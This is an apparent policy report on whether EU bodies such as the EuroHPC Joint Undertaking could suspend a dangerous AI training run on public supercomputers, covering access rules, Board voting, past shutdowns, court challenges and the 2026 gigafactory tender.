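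An earlier EU initiative went a little further. It was to give access only to companies that met the EU's guidelines for responsible AI, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission opens access to supercomputers to accelerate AI development*. The EU could have used this condition to turn away a careless company, but it would have been harder to use against one that took care and still built a model more capable than anyone expected.

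When the Council of the EU agreed its position on AI Factories in 2024, it called on the Governing Board to define special access conditions for the AI supercomputers, as EU Reporter noted. The Council was thinking mainly of start-ups and small companies, but the Board could also write an explicit rule requiring developers to test their models during training and allowing the Joint Undertaking to suspend a project that failed.

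To apply such a rule, the Joint Undertaking would need better information than it usually gets. Users promise a report, but it comes after their allocation has ended. The host's monthly figures show how many hours a project has used, but not what its model can do. Unless developers had to share test results during a training run, the Joint Undertaking might not learn that a model was dangerous until it was finished.

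### The winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The largest publicly known award to a single AI developer is the prize in the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The European Commission and the Joint Undertaking launched this competition in February 2026 to encourage large European AI models. Applicants had two months to propose a general-purpose model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). EUROPA will build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages.

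The prize is up to 2.5% of overall EuroHPC computing capacity for one year, on one or more AI-optimised supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Domyn (2026) confirms the percentage and the duration. Neither of them says how many chips this means, but the Joint Undertaking's chip counts from January 2026 allow an estimate, first for the supercomputers then in operation and then with JUPITER and two other new machines included:

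0.025 × 30,324 ≈ 760 chips

0.025 × (30,324 + 27,104) ≈ 1,440 chips.

Measuring capacity by speed gives a similar result. EuroHPC JU expected the combined machines to reach about 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. JUPITER provides about half of that with its 24,000 chips, so 2.5% of the total equals about 1,200 of them. All these figures are upper limits because the prize is "up to" 2.5%. New AI supercomputers will raise the total capacity.

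Over a full year, 1,440 chips provide about 12.6 million chip-hours. LUMI reported that four start-ups in the previous competition shared 8 million hours on LUMI and Leonardo, an average of 2 million each. The Joint Undertaking controls at most half the time on any machine, so EUROPA's award of 2.5% of all capacity is at least 5% of the time the Joint Undertaking can allocate.

### What EUROPA would lose

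If the Joint Undertaking withdrew the award on the first day, EUROPA would lose up to 12.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about €25 million to replace at an illustrative rental price of €2 per chip-hour. If the award were withdrawn halfway through the year, the project would lose about 6.3 million chip-hours, which would cost about €13 million to replace. It would also lose access to EPICURE, a free service in which specialists help holders of EuroHPC time make their code run faster.

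EUROPA could keep its work if it had copied a recent checkpoint to outside storage. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint for a 400-billion-parameter model is 5.6 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 75 minutes. It would then need somewhere else to continue training.

Domyn may have such a place. The company says it is building a large supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates, but its prize announcement does not say how many chips the machine will have, where it will be or whether EUROPA will use it. Reports in June put the number at 6,000 Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) traced this number to a single newsletter, *AI Weekly*, and neither the Commission nor the Joint Undertaking mentions the figure in its announcement.

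If the figure is right and the machine is ready, the public time is a fairly small part of what the project could use. A Blackwell chip can do a little over twice as much training work as an H100, which makes 6,000 of them equivalent to about 13,500 H100s. Even if all 1,440 public chips were as good as an H100, they would provide only about a tenth of the combined capacity. The private cluster could replace the entire public award in less than six weeks:

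12.6 million chip-hours ÷ 13,500 ≈ 930 hours, or 39 days.

Domyn also sells AI systems to banks, manufacturers and governments, so it might have to take those chips away from paying customers. If only a third of the cluster were free, the same work would take about four months, which would delay the model but not end the project.

If Domyn's own supercomputer were late, EUROPA would have to rent chips or ask for time from a country's share of a EuroHPC machine. As an Italian company, Domyn could apply for time from Italy's share of Leonardo if it met the Italian conditions. Without rented chips or national time, training would stop until Domyn's supercomputer opened.

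The Commission would also have to act against a project that it chose and presented as proof that Europe can build advanced AI on its own infrastructure. EUROPA's declared purpose is civilian, so under rules like CINECA's the host would need evidence of misuse or a security problem to end its access early. The award lasts only a year, which limits the time for withdrawing access. EUROPA has also promised to make its model openly available, and once it does, others can copy it and run it on their own computers.

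## When public supercomputers were shut down, closed to users or redirected

European computing centres withheld supercomputers from users long before AI Factories existed. In the spring of 2020 they gave coronavirus research priority over other work, and in May several closed their machines to all users after a series of break-ins. The machines belonged to universities and national centres, since the Joint Undertaking's first supercomputers opened only in 2021. But some of these institutions now run computers for the Joint Undertaking, and their staff would have to carry out any order to stop a project.

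### The intrusions of May 2020

On 11 May 2020, the University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, a British research supercomputer, offline. The reason given in its status message was a "security exploitation", according to the security company Duo. Within a week, centres in Germany and Switzerland had found intruders on their machines too. Data Center Dynamics and Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reported the main closures.

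| Operator | Systems | Date in May 2020 | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Edinburgh | ARCHER | 11 | Took it offline |
| bwHPC, the research computing service of Baden-Württemberg | Hawk and four other clusters | By 13 | Closed them to users |
| Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ), near Munich | Its high-performance computers | 14 | Closed them to users but let jobs run |
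| Jülich Supercomputing Centre | JUWELS, JURECA and JUDAC | 14 | Shut them down |
| Technical University of Dresden | Taurus | 14 | Shut it down |

Hawk was at HLRS in Stuttgart, so all three members of the Gauss Centre closed machines in the same week. Jülich now hosts JUPITER for this alliance.

The most detailed account is LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), an interview with the centre's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller. The intruders used hijacked user accounts to move from local computers to a supercomputer and then from one centre to the next. LRZ immediately disconnected the affected systems from the network and told users that the computers were still working but nobody could fetch results online.

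That falls somewhere between suspending a user and shutting a machine down. A developer's queued jobs would keep training its model until they ended, but the developer could not access the saved checkpoints. This might be a sensible first step if an authority feared that the developer would move its model elsewhere, because cancelling a job still leaves the developer able to access its files. However, the model would keep improving in the meantime.

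Kranzlmüller also said that LRZ would notice at once if large amounts of data left the centre without prior arrangement with the scientists involved. A developer that copied out a checkpoint of several terabytes without notice might therefore be noticed, but the transfer could finish before anyone intervened.

LRZ acted quickly once it knew about the intruders, but they may have been there for about four months before the closure, since Kranzlmüller dated the first hacks to the beginning of the year. A host could take just as long to notice a dangerous model.

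Reopening the machines took much longer than closing them. On 1 June, 18 days after the closure, LRZ's users were still locked out. The centre hoped to let them back within days, but only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., so that staff could watch the systems more closely. Every user needed new passwords and keys. LRZ had closed the machines on its own authority, but it planned to consult the other Gauss centres, as well as the Bavarian police and prosecutors investigating the attack, before deciding on the reopening.

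In Edinburgh, the intruders had affected only "a small number of user accounts", according to a university statement quoted by the Scottish news site DIGIT. The university nevertheless disabled access for everyone while it investigated the extent of the problem, and planned to restore the service on 22 May, 11 days after the shutdown. Researchers had been using ARCHER for work on the coronavirus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020), and they lost access too.

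The closures are good evidence that an operator can stop a public machine quickly without an order from its funders, but much weaker evidence that an EU body could have a dangerous training run stopped. The operators were defending their own systems against intruders, and legitimate users had an interest in getting the intruders out. A developer with a valid allocation could object to being stopped, and the host could not cite damage to its own machine as a reason.

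Ownership by the Joint Undertaking would probably not have changed the procedure. The model hosting agreement that EuroHPC JU drew up in 2022 requires the host to inform the Joint Undertaking and users "without delay" about incidents that affect the machine's use. The Joint Undertaking would therefore have been notified at about the same time as the users. The host can act just as independently against a single user. PetaSC's *Access Policy of the Discoverer supercomputer* (2024) allows the operations manager of Discoverer, a co-owned EuroHPC machine in Sofia, to revoke a user's access for violations.

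### Priority for COVID-19 research

Two months before the break-ins, the centres had started to redirect computing time to coronavirus projects. Researchers then applied for time on the largest machines in Spain, Italy, Switzerland, Germany and France through an association, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE). Applicants to its regular calls waited about five months for an answer. PRACE set up a fast-track call for coronavirus projects. According to PRACE, a small scientific committee evaluated these applications within one week, and successful projects could start as soon as possible.

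The call text, PRACE (2020), is dated 24 March. It suggested projects of three to six months that used 30 to 50 million core hours, where a core hour is one processor core working for one hour. At the upper end, a three-month project would keep about 23,000 cores busy:

50,000,000 core hours ÷ (91 days × 24 hours) ≈ 22,900.

PRACE reviewed 83 proposals from 21 countries and gave 30 COVID-19 projects more than 500 million core hours in total, according to Scientific Computing World's *PRACE announces additional computing hours for COVID-19 research*. That is enough to occupy SuperMUC-NG, then LRZ's largest machine with about 311,000 cores, for 67 days. Other centres and research infrastructures opened their own priority access routes, which PRACE listed in *European HPC ecosystem rallies to support the fight against COVID-19*.

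The centres could do this without emergency powers because they already decided which applications to accept, and they chose to accept some much faster than others. PRACE announced how much time the new projects received, without mentioning any cancelled jobs. Other users probably waited longer in queues and received less time in later rounds. If a large AI training run had been under way, urgent jobs might have delayed it, but its team would have kept its allocation and files.

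The EU helped fund PRACE through its research programme Horizon 2020, but the association and the centres made the decisions. As in the security shutdowns, the people running the machines acted for reasons that most of their users shared, and neither episode involved a dangerous AI model.

### Exclusion by country

Access rules can also exclude everyone in a particular country without any review of their projects. The EU's share of EuroHPC computing time is meant for users in its member states and in countries associated with its funding programmes.

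Neither Russia nor Belarus was associated with any of these programmes when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so an institute in Moscow or Minsk had no ordinary claim to the Union's computing time for the EU to withdraw. Under the 2021 regulation, the Governing Board can admit users from any other country in justified cases, taking the Union's interests into account. Such an institute would therefore remain excluded unless the Board decided to admit it.

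Because the test depends on location, a Russian physicist employed by a university in Helsinki would pass it, but might still be subject to a host's own restrictions on certain nationalities, such as those at CINECA.

The embargo rule in the first access policy could apply to a single company, because it covered persons as well as countries. It also excluded commercial users who faced another "relevant restriction" on access to EU resources, according to Axner. If the Council of the EU put a developer on a sanctions list, the developer would lose the right to buy computing time, and the Joint Undertaking would not have to judge its project. But the EU imposes sanctions for foreign policy reasons, so a European start-up with a worrying model would be an unlikely target.

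### The EU's right to emergency access

When the Council of the EU re-established the Joint Undertaking in July 2021, it cited the pandemic as a reason to invest in supercomputers and strengthened the rule on emergencies. Under the access policy adopted by the Governing Board on 5 March 2021, the Board could choose to grant "a small percentage" of time without a call for applications, either to strategic European initiatives or in a crisis. Under Article 17(9) of the July regulation, the Executive Director must grant direct access if the Union requests it, and does not have to wait for a Board meeting.

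The Union can make such a request for essential emergency services, including those related to health and climate, for crisis management, and for cases it considers essential to its security and defence. The article that directs the machines towards civilian applications exempts this access, so a military user could qualify. The access can be temporary or permanent, according to the recitals. The Council did not name the institution that makes the request for the Union, but it would presumably be the Commission, which represents the Union on the Governing Board.

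Article 17(9) does not limit how much computing time the Union may request. It leaves the practical conditions to the Board, and a EuroHPC JU presentation in Lisbon mentions "special conditions" for urgent computing that the Board decides. The Executive Director must grant the request, but the Board's conditions could determine how much time the Union gets and how soon.

The limits are clearer for long-term projects that the EU considers strategic, which have a separate route under Article 17(8). EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) records that Destination Earth applied through this route on 1 October 2024. The Executive Director assessed whether the request was relevant, and the Commission confirmed that the initiative was strategic. The Executive Director then carried out a technical assessment and passed the result to the Board,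 which gave its approval on 27 November. The procedure took 57 days, even though the 2021 regulation already named Destination Earth as an example of a strategic initiative.

The Board gave Destination Earth 5% of the Joint Undertaking's time on each of five machines, including JUPITER. This was half of the time available to strategic initiatives, so the limit for all of them together is 10%. A meeting summary by WLCG, the computing network for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, also gives 10% and describes the evaluation as "political". The Joint Undertaking's share of JUPITER is equivalent to at most 12,000 chips, so Destination Earth's 5% is equivalent to at most about 600.

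Destination Earth may also use the other half of the strategic quota until another initiative needs it, and the Board can reduce the project's time on a machine if some of it goes unused. The Joint Undertaking can therefore take back computing time in the middle of an award because of competing demand or underuse. A safety condition could work the same way if an AI developer's award included it from the start.

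Under Article 17(11), the Board can also move the Union's access time between categories of users or activities to make better use of the machines. This would be a crude way to stop one AI company, because every other company in its category would lose time too.

### Jobs that are already running

The Council did not say in Article 17(9) whether an emergency user may displace a job already running. The model hosting agreement does not settle this either, and its article on access time has no shorter notice period for emergencies than the usual 15 working days. A host might reasonably treat an emergency request from the Executive Director as a different kind of instruction and act at once, but it could also insist on the notice.

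Centres also face practical difficulties in using supercomputers to help with decisions during a crisis. *HPC for Urgent Decision-Making* (Marazakis et al., 2022) lists technical and organisational challenges that include displacing running jobs, providing secure access at short notice and moving large datasets quickly. In 2024, the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center was still proposing a protocol for urgent access to Europe's largest machines, and ways to pay for it, in its *Urgent Computing Policy recommendations whitepaper*.

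A centre can often free chips without cancelling any jobs, by stopping new jobs from starting and letting the current ones finish. If jobs may run for at most 24 hours and end at evenly spaced times, about half of the chips are free after 12 hours and all of them after a day.

Suppose EUROPA, the consortium that won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, is training its model on 1,200 of JUPITER's chips, and the Commission requests 6,000 chips to forecast a major flood. If Jülich holds back all new jobs on the Union's half of the machine, the forecasters get their chips in about 12 hours. EUROPA's current job runs to its time limit and saves a checkpoint, and its next job waits in the queue until enough chips are free.

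But the flood forecasters need only half of the Union's 12,000 chips, so Jülich could let EUROPA continue and delay a group of physicists instead. Article 17(9) entitles the Commission to obtain time for the forecasters, but not to choose which project gives it up.

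## Who would vote to withhold computing time, and who could challenge it

Suppose a start-up is training a model on 1,000 chips of an AI Factory's supercomputer, using the Union's share of the computing time. The European Commission learns that an early version of the model can find and exploit weaknesses in the software that controls power grids. The start-up discovered this in its own sealed tests and has broken no rule. The Commission wants the run suspended while specialists examine the model, but it cannot order this itself because the Joint Undertaking owns the machine and holds the contract with the host. It has to persuade the Executive Director or win a vote on the Governing Board.

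### What the Executive Director can do alone

The Executive Director is the Joint Undertaking's legal representative. Under the Statutes, the rules annexed to the 2021 regulation, the Director monitors how hosts run the machines, including how they allocate the Union's computing time and whether they respect users' access rights. The Director's staff administer the hosting agreements. If the start-up had broken its terms, the Director could probably, without consulting the Board, ask the host to enforce them.

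But the start-up has kept to its terms, and the Council of the EU gave the Director no express power to stop a project that does so. The only emergency power in the Director's list of tasks is to allocate time to crisis users. The Director also works "with complete independence" within the powers of the office, so the Commission can ask for a suspension but not order one.

The Commission has some influence over the Director. It proposes the candidates and any extension after the first four-year term, and the Board can dismiss a Director only on the Commission's proposal. Even so, a cautious Director would want the Board's backing before stopping a lawful project, because the Joint Undertaking might have to defend the decision in court.

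The Commission could also threaten to suspend the Union's funding, which it may do if the Joint Undertaking fails to meet the conditions attached to the money. That would put pressure on the whole organisation but would not stop the start-up's computing job.

### Votes on supercomputers the Joint Undertaking owns

The Board's members must try to reach consensus before they vote. The Union always holds 50% of the votes, which the Commission's representative casts as a block. The states hold the other 50%, and how they divide it depends on the subject. The Council of the EU set the rules for supercomputers in 2021 and added those for gigafactories in 2026.

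| Decision | How the states divide their 50% | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Access conditions for the Union's time on an owned supercomputer | Equally among all Participating States | The Union and at least half of the states' votes |
| Launching a tender for a supercomputer, or transferring, selling or decommissioning it | By contribution to that machine | 75% of all votes |
| Conditions for the Union's time at a gigafactory | Among EU member states only | The Union and 55% of member states, with 65% of their population |
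| Matters concerning a gigafactory's Public Governance Body | By committed contribution to that gigafactory | 75% of all votes |

The Commission would most likely ask the Board for a new access condition that allows the Joint Undertaking to suspend projects like this one. It would need the support of at least 20 of the 39 Participating States. Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's, and the 12 non-EU countries vote too, so Germany alone could not block a condition on the Union's half of JUPITER. Absent members count towards the total, so staying away has the same effect as voting no.

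Under all of these rules, a motion needs the Union's vote to pass. For example, states worried about EUROPA could not use the Board to stop it while the Commission supported it.

An order against one named start-up may not be an "access condition", but the Board already decides on individual projects when it approves the final selection for Regular access. It is also responsible for any task that the Council did not give to another body, and the same majority applies. A state that had paid for the machine might object that stopping a job is part of operating it, since the recitals reserve votes on operation for the Union and the states that contribute. But the Council listed the decisions that require weighted votes, and suspending a user is not one of them.

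Shutting the machine down permanently would require a weighted vote. At JUPITER, where Germany is the only state that has paid, the Union and Germany would each have 50% of the vote, so both would have to agree, and they would have to wait until the five-year minimum before decommissioning had passed. A temporary shutdown is not on the list of decisions that need a weighted vote, so the Commission and 20 states might be able to order one, but Germany would surely object if countries that had paid nothing shut down a computer that is half its own.

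After a vote, the Director would pass the decision to the host, and the hosting agreement would determine how quickly the host had to act. The host's government could still give the start-up computing time from the national share. In January 2026 the Council of the EU removed the requirement in Article 16 of the regulation that the use of EuroHPC supercomputers focus on civilian applications, which had covered both shares. The recitals from 2021 still mention that focus, but the Joint Undertaking can no longer rely on Article 16 to object to a military project that uses Germany's share.

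### Votes on a gigafactory

If the start-up were using the Union's time at a gigafactory, the Commission would need the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. Non-EU countries have no vote on the conditions for this time. The population requirement makes large countries matter much more than they do in a vote on JUPITER. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, slightly too little to block a condition without another state's help.

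Each gigafactory will also have a Public Governance Body, made up of representatives from the Commission and the states that fund the site. This body must approve certain foreign access agreements and major changes at the site. Governing Board decisions related to this body need 75% of all votes. The Union holds 50% of the votes regardless of how much it has paid, and the funding states divide the rest according to the money they have committed.

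Imagine a gigafactory for which Belgium has committed €120 million and Luxembourg €80 million. Their votes would be

Belgium: 50% × 120 ÷ (120 + 80) = 30%

Luxembourg: 50% × 80 ÷ (120 + 80) = 20%.

The Union and Belgium could pass a motion with 80% of the votes. The Union and Luxembourg would have only 70%, so Belgium could block a motion by voting against it or not attending. Belgium and Luxembourg could not pass a motion against the Union, because together they have only 50%.

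More generally, if a state provides a fraction *s* of the national money, the Union and all the other funding states have

50% + 50% × (1 − *s*)

of the votes. This falls below 75% when *s* is greater than one half. A state that pays more than half of the national contribution therefore has a veto, while one that pays exactly half can be outvoted. If only one state funds the site, it holds 50%, and neither it nor the Union can pass a motion alone.

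The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) explains that negotiators adjusted the states' voting rights to fit the Board's new tasks. The weighted vote covers the Board's decisions about the panel, but each site's hosting agreement will set the panel's working arrangements, so the panel could use a different voting rule. The states' weighted voting rights end when the equipment changes owner or the EU's contract to buy computing time expires.

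The consortium that pays for most of the site has no vote on the Governing Board, but it keeps its "management and operational autonomy" under the 2026 rules. If the Board voted to withhold the Union's computing time, the start-up could still buy time from the consortium.

### A safety stop by a research body

Even a unanimous Board may pursue only the objectives in the regulation, because the Statutes set this limit for every body of the Joint Undertaking. Those objectives include building computers, developing European technology and widening the use of supercomputing, but not protecting the public from dangerous AI. The Council based the regulation on Articles 187 and 188 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 187 allows the Union to set up joint undertakings to carry out its research programmes efficiently, and Article 188 covers how the Council adopts the rules.

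The Commission's best argument comes from a binding article in the 2024 amendment on AI Factories, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024). A project can get time on an AI-optimised supercomputer, or on a machine upgraded for AI, only if the AI it proposes to develop is "trustworthy and ethical" and respects the Union's values.

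The Council did not define "trustworthy" in the amendment, but the Commission could point to the guidelines its expert group published in 2019, which include technical robustness and safety among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. It could also argue that a safety condition is compatible with widening the use of the machines, because if the Joint Undertaking suspends one project, another can use the hours. A public computing centre can arguably refuse an unsafe project without becoming a safety regulator, just as a public laboratory can refuse to host an unsafe experiment.

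At a gigafactory, the Commission could also argue on security grounds, because the hosting agreement must provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the Union to safeguard its strategic interests, autonomy or security. The Council of the EU seems to have been thinking mostly of foreign ownership and foreign customers, but a model that can attack power grids is plausibly a security matter too.

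The start-up's lawyers would reply that the 2024 rule tests only proposals. The start-up passed that test when it received its hours, and the Council said nothing about retesting a project halfway through. They could add that JUPITER belongs to the high-end class, so the rule may not apply to its main chips. For gigafactories, they could cite the Board's duty to ensure access to the Union's computing time for eligible users in the EU and associated countries.

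Their broader objection would concern the treaty. If the Board could stop training runs that the AI Act allows, the Council would have created a second AI regulator without the European Parliament's consent. The EU regulates the risks of AI through the AI Act, which has its own authorities, procedures and penalties. Parliament and the Council adopted the Act together, mainly under the treaty's article on the internal market. Parliament has much less say over the Joint Undertaking. Parliament's resolution of December 2025, *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), was an opinion in a consultation, which the Council did not have to follow.

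The lawyers could also cite the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, in which the Court of Justice limited the delegation of broad policy choices to separate bodies. The Court was more permissive in 2014, when it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to restrict short selling, but the legislature had closely defined that power. The phrase "trustworthy and ethical" leaves the Board much more room for judgement.

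The Commission has the better case when the Joint Undertaking refuses a new project on an AI-optimised machine, because the Council made trustworthiness a condition of eligibility. It also has a reasonable case for suspending a start-up's running project if the Board had already adopted a specific safety test and the start-up had accepted it with its award. If the Board adopted the test only after training had begun, the start-up could argue that it had relied on a lawful award, and EU law protects such reliance to some extent. Shutting down the whole machine would be hardest to justify, because it would take computing time away from everyone whose access the Joint Undertaking is supposed to widen.

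### When a decision cannot wait

The Board must hold only two ordinary meetings a year. The Commission can request an extraordinary meeting on its own, while the states need a majority of their representatives to do so. The chair convenes it, and the vice-chair, who is the Commission's representative, can stand in if necessary.

The Statutes contain no notice period for meetings and no provision on written votes, so both depend on the Board's rules of procedure, which it amended for the second time in 2025, according to EuroHPC JU. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, another EU body whose board has members from the Commission and national governments, requires at least 14 days' notice of board meetings (ECCC, 2022). In 14 days, the start-up could complete almost a quarter of a two-month training run.

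A written vote can be faster. On 13 January 2026 the Council of the EU asked national ambassadors to agree to a written procedure for the gigafactory amendment, and the regulation is dated 16 January. But the governments had negotiated that text for months, whereas the Board would be seeing the evidence about the start-up's model for the first time, and 20 governments would have to be persuaded to vote yes.

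The Commission might also hesitate to send that evidence to everyone on the Board. A description of how a model attacks power grids is dangerous, and the recipients would include governments outside the EU. The chairs of the three industry associations normally attend as observers, and a competitor of the start-up could belong to one of those associations. Board members and observers must keep sensitive information confidential, and the Board's rules must address conflicts of interest, but sending the evidence to so many people would still increase the risk of a leak.

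The Board could avoid most of this by deciding in advance. It could adopt a condition under which the Executive Director may suspend a project for 14 days if its model fails a specified safety test, and must then ask the Board whether to continue the suspension. The Statutes allow the Board to delegate tasks to the Director, but the Council gave the Board the job of defining access conditions, so the Board should choose the test itself and delegate only the decision to apply it.

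With such a rule, the Director could order the suspension that same Monday, and a cooperative host could cancel the job within minutes. Without it, the Commission would have to rely on a quick Board vote or on the host's willingness to act. The host would have trouble using its own security rules, because the model has not attacked anything and the start-up has not misused its account.

A change to the regulation would come far too late for this start-up. The Council of the EU adopted the gigafactory amendment 185 days after the Commission proposed it on 15 July 2025.

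### Challenging the decision in court

If the Board or the Director suspended the project using public powers, the start-up could ask the General Court of the EU to annul the decision under Article 263 of the treaty. It would normally have two months to file. It could argue that the Joint Undertaking lacked the power to act, broke the law or its own procedure, or used its power for an improper purpose. A member state can also bring such a case, and does not have to show that the decision affects it directly, so Germany could contest an order that interfered with its half of JUPITER.

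A suspension under the user's contract would probably lead to a contract dispute. The EU courts hear such disputes involving the Joint Undertaking only if the contract gives them jurisdiction. Otherwise, a national court hears them. The start-up might also sue the host, and a German court can issue an urgent injunction within days. The European Ombudsman can investigate a complaint against the Joint Undertaking but cannot overturn its decision.

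**Interim relief.** Filing for annulment does not restart the training run, and a final judgment often takes more than a year, so the start-up would also ask the President of the General Court to suspend the decision in the meantime. It would have to show that it has an arguable case and risks serious, irreparable harm before the judgment. The President would then weigh its interests against the public's. In very urgent cases, the President can issue a temporary order before hearing the other side.

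EU judges rarely treat lost money as irreparable, because a court can award it later. The start-up would therefore have to show more, such as a real risk of collapse. It would have a better chance of protecting its files if the host planned to delete the only copy of the latest checkpoint, because a judgment a year later could not restore it. The President could order the Joint Undertaking, the host's contracting partner, to have the files preserved while leaving the training suspended.

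To assess proportionality, the judges would ask whether the suspension could achieve its purpose, whether a milder measure would have worked and whether the burden on the start-up was excessive. The start-up could argue that suspending its access was pointless if it could rent chips elsewhere and continue its work. The Joint Undertaking could answer that a delay gives the AI Act's authorities time to examine the model, and that it does not have to provide public chips just because private ones are available.

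A two-week suspension of one project, with its files intact, would be fairly easy to defend in court. A permanent ban would need much stronger evidence, and a shutdown of the whole machine would probably fail in court if the host could have cancelled only the job in question. The Joint Undertaking would also have to give reasons and normally hear the start-up before acting. The EU courts accept a hearing afterwards when advance warning would defeat the measure, as when the EU freezes terrorist suspects' funds. The Joint Undertaking could make a similar argument if it feared that the start-up, once warned, would copy its model elsewhere.

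**Damages.** The Joint Undertaking must compensate people for damage that its staff cause in their work, but an unlawful decision does not automatically entitle the start-up to money. It would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, an actual loss, and a direct link between them. At an illustrative price of €2 per chip-hour, replacing the computing time lost in a two-week suspension would cost

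1,000 chips × 14 days × 24 hours × €2 = €672,000.

If the start-up had received its time for free, the Joint Undertaking could reduce this loss by giving the hours back later. Profits lost because the model was late could be much larger, but they are harder to prove. The Joint Undertaking would have to pay any award from its own resources, which also fund its computers.

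## The 2026 gigafactory tender: buying computing time instead of owning machines

The Joint Undertaking owns JUPITER, so it can tell the host to stop a job. It will not be able to rely on ownership at the AI Gigafactories in the 2026 tender, because it plans to buy computing time there from the companies that own the chips.

### Part-ownership or guaranteed purchase

Under Article 12b of the amended regulation, the Union can provide its 17% either by paying towards the computing equipment, in which case the Joint Undertaking owns the corresponding part, or by promising in advance to buy access time of the same value. The states must at least match the Union's contribution in either case. The Council of the EU leaves all the running costs to the consortium.

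Either arrangement lasts at least five years. If the Joint Undertaking's part of the equipment then passes to the consortium, the Union receives computing time worth the equipment's remaining value.

Before the tender, EuroHPC JU explained that a part-owner would pay upfront, while a buyer of computing time would spread its payments over about five years. At that stage, each consortium was to choose which arrangement it preferred. The total paid for computing time would have included an allowance for the consortium's cost of capital, so that the two arrangements were equal in value. At an illustrative 8% a year, €100 million on opening day is worth about as much as five year-end payments of €25 million, or €125 million in total.

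In 2025, draft slides by EuroHPC JU proposed a more generous scheme, with public grants of up to 35% of the equipment cost, and mentioned buying computing time as another option. When the tender launched on 30 July 2026, buying time was the only form of support left. The Joint Undertaking and several states will jointly buy time from the winners, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) limits the cost of this purchase to 17% of the equipment cost. For a consortium whose capital costs 8% a year, a promise of €100 million in five yearly instalments is worth only about €80 million on opening day.

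Buying computing time instead of owning part of the machines changes what the EU could withhold. A part-owner would have paid already, so it would have no later payments to withhold, but it would own some of the chips. At a site with 40,000 chips, a 17% share would be 6,800. The Joint Undertaking might have been able to keep a project off those, but the consortium would still run them and could move the project to the other 33,200. A buyer owns no chips, but it can threaten to stop its payments.

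The Joint Undertaking could still become a part-owner if an existing AI Factory grew into a gigafactory. Under Article 12b, the Union's earlier spending on the factory would then count towards its 17%, and the Joint Undertaking would own the corresponding part of the larger site.

### Seven sites in two phases

Each site would open with a smaller number of chips and expand if more public money becomes available.

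| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2, in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
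| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The EU has committed only the money for phase 1, a total of €1 billion across the seven sites. Stan (2026) contrasts that sum with the €30 billion in the headline of *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028 to 2034 budget, which the EU has yet to adopt, and on the creation of a successor to the Joint Undertaking.

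Each winning consortium will sign a Framework Contract, which sets the general terms, and a first Specific Contract, which covers the purchases in phase 1. The Joint Undertaking signs and manages both for itself and for the states buying computing time. The consortium then has up to 18 months to open the site. Payments run for five years, starting once the site passes a technical audit.

Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, expects the award decisions in early 2027 and the contracts after that. If a consortium signs in June 2027, its site must open by December 2028. Until a site opens, the EU has no computing time there to withhold.

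The Framework Contract lasts six and a half years, so one signed in mid-2027 would expire around the end of 2033, when the Joint Undertaking is due to close. According to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), preliminary slides from June, a Specific Contract can run for up to 24 months after the Framework Contract expires. Another EU body might therefore have to manage the last purchases.

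**Deadlines.** All bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October the Spanish news site Economía Digital reported that the Commission had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December (*Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). The lack of bids by then is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because consortia bidding for such large contracts often submit in the last few days before the deadline.

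On 5 November EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. It also told all bidders to submit again through new links because, for technical reasons, it would disregard bids and drafts already in the system. According to the June slides, the states' commitments would become binding six weeks before the deadline. If that still applies, commitments for the medium sites will become binding on 24 December 2026.

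**Bidders.** By 6 December there was no news of which consortia had bid for the large sites, but some had announced plans to bid. In November the telecoms companies Nokia and Telia joined the cloud providers Verda and Nscale and the energy storage company Skeleton in a Nordic-Baltic bid, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026).

A Spanish group bidding for a gigafactory includes Telefónica, the construction company ACS, the bank Santander and the AI company Multiverse Computing. It also includes two public bodies, the Catalan government and SETT, a Spanish state company that invests in technology. In late September the group was far from meeting the EU's timetable, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). If the group wins, the two public bodies may have a say in running the site as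 members of the consortium. The Union would not have that say because it would be a customer.

### How much of a site the public money buys

In phase 1 the EU and the states will together spend at least €400 million at each large site that qualifies for the full EU amount. At an illustrative price of €2 per chip-hour, that buys

€400 million ÷ €2 = 200 million chip-hours.

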